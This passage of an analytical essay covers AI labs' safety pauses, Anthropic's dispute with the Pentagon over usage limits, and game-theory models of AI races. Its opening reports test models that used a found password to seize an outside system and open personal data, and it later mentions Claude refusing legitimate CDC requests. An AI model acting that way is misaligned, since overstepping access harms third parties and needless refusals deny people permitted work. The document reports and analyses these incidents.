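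Anthropic's August pause also followed incidents during testing. The company's prospectus describes four models that reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. One model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of an outside organisation's system. It then changed settings and opened someone's personal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic notified those affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to escape human oversight.

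Afterwards Anthropic suspended some of its hacking tests and its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, of 31 August, described the training-environment pause as several weeks long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the pause either didn't affect that model much or fitted into its schedule.

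Stopping after an accident is weaker evidence of a lab's priorities than stopping before one. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so even leaders who cared only about profit would have had reason to fix the systems.

Organisations don't always stop when they see a problem. NASA, for example, kept flying after the foam strike on Atlantis. OpenAI stopped twice within two months and found real flaws while it was stopped. But eleven days is short, and OpenAI hasn't published how much this will delay its next model.

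### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced the broadest slowdown in the table. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but would now wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

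The essay announced other measures too:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also limited the use of one model inside the company while it runs more tests.
- It is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months, indefinitely.
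- It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

Amodei wrote that the six-week delay was a substantial concession because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He added in a footnote that smaller-scale research would continue and make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also kept selling its existing models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released on 9 November.

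The waiting period is the smallest of these concessions. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, but Amodei wants the law to make every leading lab wait 60 to 90. During the 14 days, Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the advantage of the new one. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and that the essay names nobody to check whether the company keeps to the 14 days.

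Anthropic probably gives up more by moving staff. A hundred people are only about 2% of its 5,300 employees, but they come from the teams that make models better, and experienced people are hard to replace. Some of their new work will help Anthropic sell its models, since better alignment also makes a model follow instructions more reliably. Amodei had told investors earlier in November that safeguards were the limiting factor in releasing models, according to a WIRED article that HeadTopics reposted as *Anthropic’s Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant’s Worst Enemy—Itself*. If he is right, putting more people on safeguards may let Anthropic sell its next models sooner.

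Publicity is the obvious alternative explanation, because Anthropic had good reason to want a story about its restraint. In the weeks before the announcement, METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's pace, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe lab. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares were listed.

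But Anthropic seems to have decided on the delay before any of that happened. It had already said in its prospectus, published on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft. The two documents almost certainly describe the same delay. If they do, criticism in November could have influenced when and how Amodei announced the decision, but could not have caused it. The same goes for a rumour that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which spread in the last weekend of November. The company has not confirmed the rumour, and some experts thought the claims exaggerated.

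The decision came after a summer of break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Amodei can truthfully say that no single incident caused it, even though the incidents made theft and misbehaviour look more urgent. Anthropic at least stopped before the next model existed, which is an earlier stage of development than when OpenAI stopped in August or September.

Scarce computing power may have made the delay easier to accept. A large training run occupies chips that could otherwise serve customers, and Anthropic had just needed to buy extra capacity at short notice. It was also building new computing systems to protect the weights, according to Scripps News. If Anthropic had to wait for those systems anyway, it gave up less by announcing a delay. No published figures show how much capacity the postponed run would have used.

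Outsiders can't check the dates either, since only Anthropic knew when it had planned to begin and will know when it does, as Tech Trenches points out. Tech Trenches still argues that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and it makes the October document better evidence of the delay than the November essay.

In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances outsiders can't see sometimes force its decisions. No outsider has identified a circumstance that forced this delay. Anthropic's policy didn't clearly require it to wait, and the company acted without first getting its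 rivals to agree.

### What six weeks might cost

Anthropic sells about $17 billion worth of its services in a 13-week quarter, so six weeks of sales come to about $7.8 billion. The delay did not cost Anthropic that amount, because customers could go on buying its existing models. A real estimate would need several figures that the company has not published:

- how many weeks later the new model will go on sale, once smaller-scale research has made up some of the time
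- how much the model would have added to weekly sales
- how many of those sales Anthropic will lose for good, because customers move to a rival, and how many it will merely make later
- what the computing power reserved for the training run does in the meantime

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the launch is delayed by four weeks and that the new model would have raised Anthropic's weekly sales of $1.3 billion by a fifth. Anthropic would give up about $1 billion in sales, or less if some customers bought later.

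The loss could also be much larger. Anthropic's sales grew by about 47% in the third quarter. If new models caused all of that growth and the delay pushed all later growth back by six weeks, later sales would be about 16% lower than without the delay. Anthropic would lose $2.7 billion in a quarter that would have brought in $17 billion. The losses would continue each quarter until it caught up, and would pass $7.8 billion in total within three quarters. This is a pessimistic case, since some customers would have increased their use of the old models anyway.

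Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11%, but each dollar of lost sales could reduce its profit by far more than 11 cents because much of its computing bill is fixed. However, if the chips meant for training let it avoid another expensive purchase at short notice, the delay could save money for a while.

Anthropic could narrow these estimates by comparing its sales before and after earlier launches and counting the customers who left when rivals had better models. Its leaders presumably made a similar calculation before deciding. In the prospectus, the company warned only that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

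### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. The rise added almost $200 billion to the company's market value. The founders' stake gained roughly $26 billion on paper.

The delay can't be credited with the whole rise. MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. The price was up only about 7% when the market opened, so more than half of the rise came later in the day.

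The shares were also already recovering. They had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, below the offer price, and had regained about 24% by the last close before the essay. They went on rising to $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). Investors who had read the prospectus had also known for five weeks about a training delay. Only the other measures and the exact length of the delay were new to them.

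Investors did not punish Anthropic for the announcement. They may have thought that six weeks would hardly affect sales, or that better safeguards would make a costly accident less likely. Some may have taken the essay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. Whatever their reasons, the pressure from shareholders was weaker than one might have feared.

Anthropic's leaders couldn't have counted on that when they chose the delay, because the company had no public share price in October. They will know more when they decide in January whether to extend it. By then they will also be preparing the company's first results since the listing, and a longer delay would be harder to defend if sales had fallen short of investors' expectations.

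## What happened when a government contract was at stake?

Several leading labs have loosened their restrictions on military use of their AI. OpenAI's usage policies ruled out "military and warfare" until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. Meta had a similar ban but made an exception in November 2024 for American national security agencies and their contractors. In 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon project, Google promised not to build weapons or other technology mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It removed that pledge from its AI principles in February 2025, along with a promise not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms.

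Google's leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. They may well have believed this, but the new rules also let the labs compete for defence work. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

Anthropic loosened its rules too. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 its terms for the Defense Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

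### A demand with a deadline

The department had been content with those terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it signed its two-year agreement with the company. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

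Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which left Michael little room for an exception.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with the department, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

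Anthropic loosened its pause pledge that same month, but it did not give way here. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

His reasons for the two limits were different. He thought fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, might one day be vital to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to control them. His objection to mass domestic surveillance was mainly political. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought this was legal only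 because the law had not caught up.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence.

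The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, but they did not reach one.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had designated it under two separate laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from all business with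 Anthropic.

The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the summer the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model already running on military systems, and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. Lin was unconvinced, partly because the government was by then discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

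The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the other designation, was more sympathetic to the government and refused in April to suspend that designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the hearing in May.

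On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but the majority thought the law was about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract.

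The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because her case concerned a different law. Together, the rulings let the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it on defence work, but they don't bar other federal agencies from buying it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because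 it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the September ruling stands for now.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It announced the same two limits Anthropic had defended and a third, on automated high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI published part of the contract, so readers can compare its wording with Anthropic's limits.

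| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract at first | OpenAI's contract as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | A usage policy written for the department | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even if it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data the government buys |
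| Autonomous weapons | None that select and attack targets without a person | None where law or department policy requires human control | Unchanged |
| What the lab can see | Not the department's requests | Use of its cloud service, through its own filters and staff with security clearance | Unchanged |

The weapons clause is the weaker of OpenAI's two main limits. It forbids the department to let the model direct a weapon on its own, but only where another rule already requires human control, and the department writes many of those rules itself. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to current laws and policies, even if they change later. The published extract gives a date for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons but none for "law, regulation, or Department policy", so OpenAI's claim may depend on clauses it hasn't published.

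OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model, which it runs in the cloud and doesn't install on drones or other devices. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Keeping the model in the cloud would prevent its use in a drone that has lost its radio link, but it might not stop someone from using the model to choose targets for a drone that is still connected.

The surveillance clause drew the most criticism, because it did not rule out legal surveillance using data the government had bought. OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March. Mills reported that Altman had approached Michael about a change after the backlash, and that the two sides had still not formally signed the new wording a day after the announcement. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar.

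The amendment is an improvement. It covers bought data, which was Amodei's main example. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring", but the new one, as written, forbids the deliberate tracking of even one American. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

But the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. An analyst who collects thousands of Americans' messages while investigating a foreign network could say that the surveillance of Americans was not deliberate. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a lawyer could read either as confirming that the law already forbids such surveillance or as limiting the ban to what the law forbids. If the second reading is right, the amendment adds little on the point where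 Amodei thought the law was out of date.

Within days, the department nonetheless accepted language from OpenAI that was close to part of what it had refused Anthropic for months. This fits Lin's finding that Anthropic's public defiance angered the government more than its contract terms did. It also suggests that Anthropic's stand and the criticism of OpenAI that followed won a concession OpenAI had not obtained on its own.

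### How much Anthropic's pledge ruled out

Amodei's statement says the military already used Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, its two exceptions had not delayed the military's adoption of its models. He meant this to reassure the department, but it also means the exceptions had so far barely restricted what the department wanted to do.

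In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, despite the dispute. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost until the department could replace them. Anthropic had never promised to stay out of warfare, and the offer would have been strange if that had been its aim.

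The hardest case for the company is a reported strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Amodei said the strike did not breach either of Anthropic's limits. By his published definition, he is probably right if a person approved the target, even if an AI model helped find it. The US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict and says people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

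A limit can therefore hold even when the harm people associate with it happens. Someone who has to approve many computer-generated targets in a day may check each one only briefly, yet the weapon would not count as fully autonomous. Anthropic's wording excludes a machine that decides alone, but it doesn't require the person who decides to have enough time or information to reject a target.

This makes the pledge narrow but doesn't make it insincere. Anthropic defended the limits it had set, and critics who wanted it to refuse all military work are asking for a different promise. Its leaders kept two restrictions under severe pressure, but they had already dropped most of the others in negotiation, and the court record doesn't show how much those had mattered to them.

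### Should a supplier set the terms?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The serious argument behind the accusation is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and that if every supplier attached its own rules, officers would need to remember which model they could use for what. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them for permission in real time if it needed an exception, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on in an emergency.

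Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the military makes military decisions and that the department was free to choose another supplier, and he offered to help it switch. A company that declines to sell something for a particular use is not vetoing that use if the buyer can go elsewhere. The district court described the supposed approval role as Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions to its limits, and found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operations.

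Anthropic also had relevant expertise on the weapons limit. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed guardrails came from the company's knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. The department knows far more about warfare, but Anthropic is better placed to judge whether Claude might mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. Deference to expertise would favour listening to Anthropic on that question, at least until the department had done its own tests of the model for that use.

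Anthropic has a weaker claim to decide on surveillance. Its knowledge of Claude helps it foresee what mass surveillance could become, but legislators should decide how much privacy citizens give up. Anthropic could still refuse to take part, as a printer may refuse to print a legal pamphlet, but it is harder to argue that the department should have deferred to Anthropic.

### What the refusal cost

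The contract itself was small for Anthropic. The company's sales averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, and the contract could have brought in little more than that over two years. Anthropic was smaller in February, but even then the contract can't have been vital. Amodei said the company had already forgone several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

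The threatened penalty was much larger, and Anthropic's leaders knew about it when they decided, which makes the case unusually good evidence. Hegseth had told Amodei in person that if Anthropic refused, it could lose its business with anyone affiliated with the department. Anthropic later told the court that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

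The worst of this did not happen. The ban on all dealings with military contractors lasted about five weeks before Lin's injunction took effect, and Anthropic's sales still grew by almost half in the third quarter. The government cited Anthropic's rising valuation as a sign that the company had not been harmed. Lin replied that the company had been doing well under the protection of her injunction. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't show how badly Anthropic would have done without the injunction.

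CNA reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. The company has an interest in claiming a high figure while it is in court, but the claim is compatible with its growth. A hypothetical loss of $3 billion would be about a tenth of its combined second- and third-quarter sales, and the company is growing fast enough that it could lose that much and still set sales records.

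Agreeing to the demand would also have hurt Anthropic. OpenAI's contract caused enough anger that the company reopened it within days, and Anthropic had more to lose than OpenAI by seeming to abandon its principles. Claude's climb up the download charts shows that refusing also brought in users. Nobody has published an estimate that compares these effects with the lost defence work. With hindsight, the refusal may have cost Anthropic little, but in February its leaders had reason to fear a heavy loss and accepted the risk.

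Lin concluded, though, that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for arguing in public. If she is right, the limits themselves did not cause all of those losses, and a company that had quietly turned down the new clause might have lost only the contract. The government denies that motive and says it would have judged the risk the same without any public statements. Anthropic could not have known in advance which account was true, and Hegseth mentioned only the clause in his ultimatum.

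### Can a lab tell whether the customer keeps to the limit?

Anthropic risked a great deal for two limits that existed only in a contract and that it had no way to enforce. According to the court's order, it is undisputed that the company cannot see the department's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model once the department has it. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Amodei said that the Minab strike had not breached the limits, but he could not have checked this in Anthropic's own systems.

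Even asking how Claude was used carried a risk for Anthropic. An Anthropic executive raised Claude's use in a military operation with a company that supplies software to the department. Michael cited this in his memo as evidence of a hostile attitude, although Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Anthropic disputed that the inquiry was meant as disapproval, according to Scientific American. If a supplier can learn about possible breaches only by asking, and asking makes it look disloyal, it will probably ask less often.

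OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect. It runs the model itself, can update the filters that screen requests, and has security-cleared engineers working with the department. It says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Filters should catch requests that openly ask for something forbidden, but they are less likely to detect mass surveillance, which may consist of thousands of ordinary requests to match an address with a phone number or summarise messages. Each request would look harmless to a reviewer who didn't know its purpose, which only the customer's staff would know.

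If OpenAI's cleared staff discovered a breach, secrecy rules would probably prevent them from describing it in public. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that layers of opacity will severely hinder anyone trying to understand the effects of military AI, TechRadar reported.

A lab could instead train the model to refuse forbidden tasks, which would work even on a network the lab cannot see. But the model will sometimes refuse permitted tasks too. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some legitimate requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The appeals court also accepted built-in refusals as a reason to fear Anthropic. By that reasoning, a lab that enforces its own limits more effectively gives the government stronger grounds for excluding it.

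OpenAI's control over its filters could raise the same fear. The department accepted it anyway, perhaps because OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and seemed less likely to use that control. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms, but that it doesn't expect this to happen. To terminate it, OpenAI would have to be sure of the breach, withdraw a tool the military relied on, and risk the treatment Anthropic received for refusing new terms.

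## Can one lab keep a costly promise if its rivals do not?

A lab that keeps a costly promise may lose business to a rival, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. Even a leader who cares about safety may then conclude that keeping the promise helps nobody. Game theory can show when that conclusion follows and what would have to change to avoid it.

### Two labs with a risky model

Suppose two labs each have a new model that needs a few more months of safety work. Each must decide whether to hold its model back or ship it now, without knowing what the other has decided. The invented scores below cover everything one lab's leader cares about, including public safety and income.

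| | Rival holds | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Our lab holds | 3 | 0 |
| Our lab ships | 4 | 1 |

The rival faces the same scores, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds, our lab gets 4 by shipping and 3 by holding. If the rival ships, our lab gets 1 by shipping and 0 by holding. Shipping is better by one point either way, so both labs ship and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held.

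This can happen even if the leader isn't greedy. A lab that holds alone scores 0 because the public is exposed to the rival's model anyway, and the lab also loses customers and influence. Someone who promised in good faith to hold, before any model was ready, could later see these scores and decide the promise had become pointless.

Now suppose that a law, the threat of lawsuits or wary customers cut the score for shipping alone from 4 to 2. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds, our lab scores 3*p* on average by holding and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, by shipping. Holding is better when *p* is above one half, so the lab now has good reason to keep its promise, but only if it thinks its rival will probably hold too. At a 60% chance, holding scores 1.8 on average and shipping 1.6; at 40%, holding scores 1.2 and shipping 1.4.

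A small penalty would not be enough. If the lone shipper's score fell only to 3, shipping would still be at least as good as holding, whatever the rival did. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) treats the penalty as a chance that a careless developer is found out and earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. In the game above, holding could be the better choice only if that chance were greater than one in four.

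Real labs also face this decision repeatedly. Suppose each lab holds until the other ships, and from then on always ships. A lab that ships first gains one point now and loses two in every later round, so holding is worthwhile if the lab gives each round at least a third as much weight as the one before. But this works only if each lab can see what the other did. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained on 30 November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. The arrangement also fails if a lab believes that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will win for good, because it expects no later rounds in which to lose points.

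### When only the first to finish wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI, which only one team can win. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

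The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, and 1 minus its "enmity", *e*, if a rival's does. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds the same amount of risk in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in *n* for *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s*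 = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that the largest possible gap in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution. The percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
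|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skip precautions. In the model, when everyone's capability is known, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Anthropic's policy since February 2026 comes close to making this behaviour a rule, because the company delays a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead.

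Adding teams to a race can make disaster less likely. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With the importance of capability (μ) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

A team's enmity toward a rival may come from principle rather than spite. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A leader who believes a rival would misuse powerful AI will accept more risk to beat that rival, much as a leader who only wants money would.

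The model leaves out that AI labs release new systems every few months and can catch up after losing a round, and that customers or courts could punish a careless winner. It also covers only what teams know about one another's capabilities, not their precautions. Knowledge of precautions matters because, in the two-lab game, a lab can hold safely only if it has good evidence that its rival is holding too. Labs might therefore do better to show each other their safeguards than their progress. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

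### How people behave in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people act under this kind of pressure by having pairs of volunteers race each other. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

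The researchers' main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers explored the data from 338 players for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their opponents. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. This is consistent with people being willing to choose safe development only while they trust their opponents to do the same.

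The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind seemed to take more risks, but this result only just reached statistical significance in one of the two fullest analyses and missed it in the other. The researchers found both patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on them. Every pair was racing, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people careless. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a dangerous AI model would mostly hurt other people.

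*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models playing the same game chose more extreme strategies than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human players here. Nobody has run the experiment on the executives of AI labs, who have more at stake and know their rivals personally.

### Offers that depend on everyone else

A lab can try to escape the dilemma by promising to keep its commitments if its rivals keep theirs. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. These offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped simultaneously under identical, verifiable terms. The offers did not define what would trigger a pause,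 what would end it or who would judge.

A promise to stop only if rivals also stop is reasonable in itself, because it doesn't require a lab to stop alone. But the more labs an agreement needs, the less likely it is. If five labs each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time (0.8^5).

The missing definitions are harder to defend. A lab could say today which capability should trigger a pause, how long the pause should last and whose word it would accept, and it would lose nothing as long as its rivals refused to pause. Without those definitions, it can later decide that the conditions have not been met. Anthropic's offer also looks narrower than it did, because Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" and now argues for slowing down instead.

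Senior staff at rival labs have at least asked the US government for help together. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter. In terms of the game, they wanted the government to use its authority to change the scores.

### What rivals did after the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed on its own only to the one that need not slow it down much. It would give embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access close to an employee's, a permanent place inside the company. The other two steps were limits on the pace of progress, which he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

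Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access (quoted in Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

All three companies kept releasing models, and Google also released several Gemini 4 models in October and November. This is only weak evidence that they ignored the call, because they had probably trained most of these models before Amodei published it, and he had asked for slower progress, not a halt. Delays to the labs' next large training runs would be better evidence that they had heeded it, but rivals seldom publish the planned and actual start dates.

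The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that OpenAI published an essay on 30 November, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and asked other labs to make the same commitment. They also argued that common standards would let a developer be careful without losing ground to rivals.

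OpenAI's essay built on one that Pachocki had published on 22 November, so it was not a response to Anthropic's delay in any strong sense. It left gaps like those in the earlier offers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it or what would happen if a lab didn't.

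OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its own figures. Pachocki has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses some improvements in reasoning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing a lab's progress would make the race more dangerous, unless the figures helped the labs agree on a limit.

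It will take months to see whether Anthropic loses customers to rivals during its delay. Market-share figures for a single day are weak evidence, since many people try a new model when it comes out and some return to the old one a week later.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

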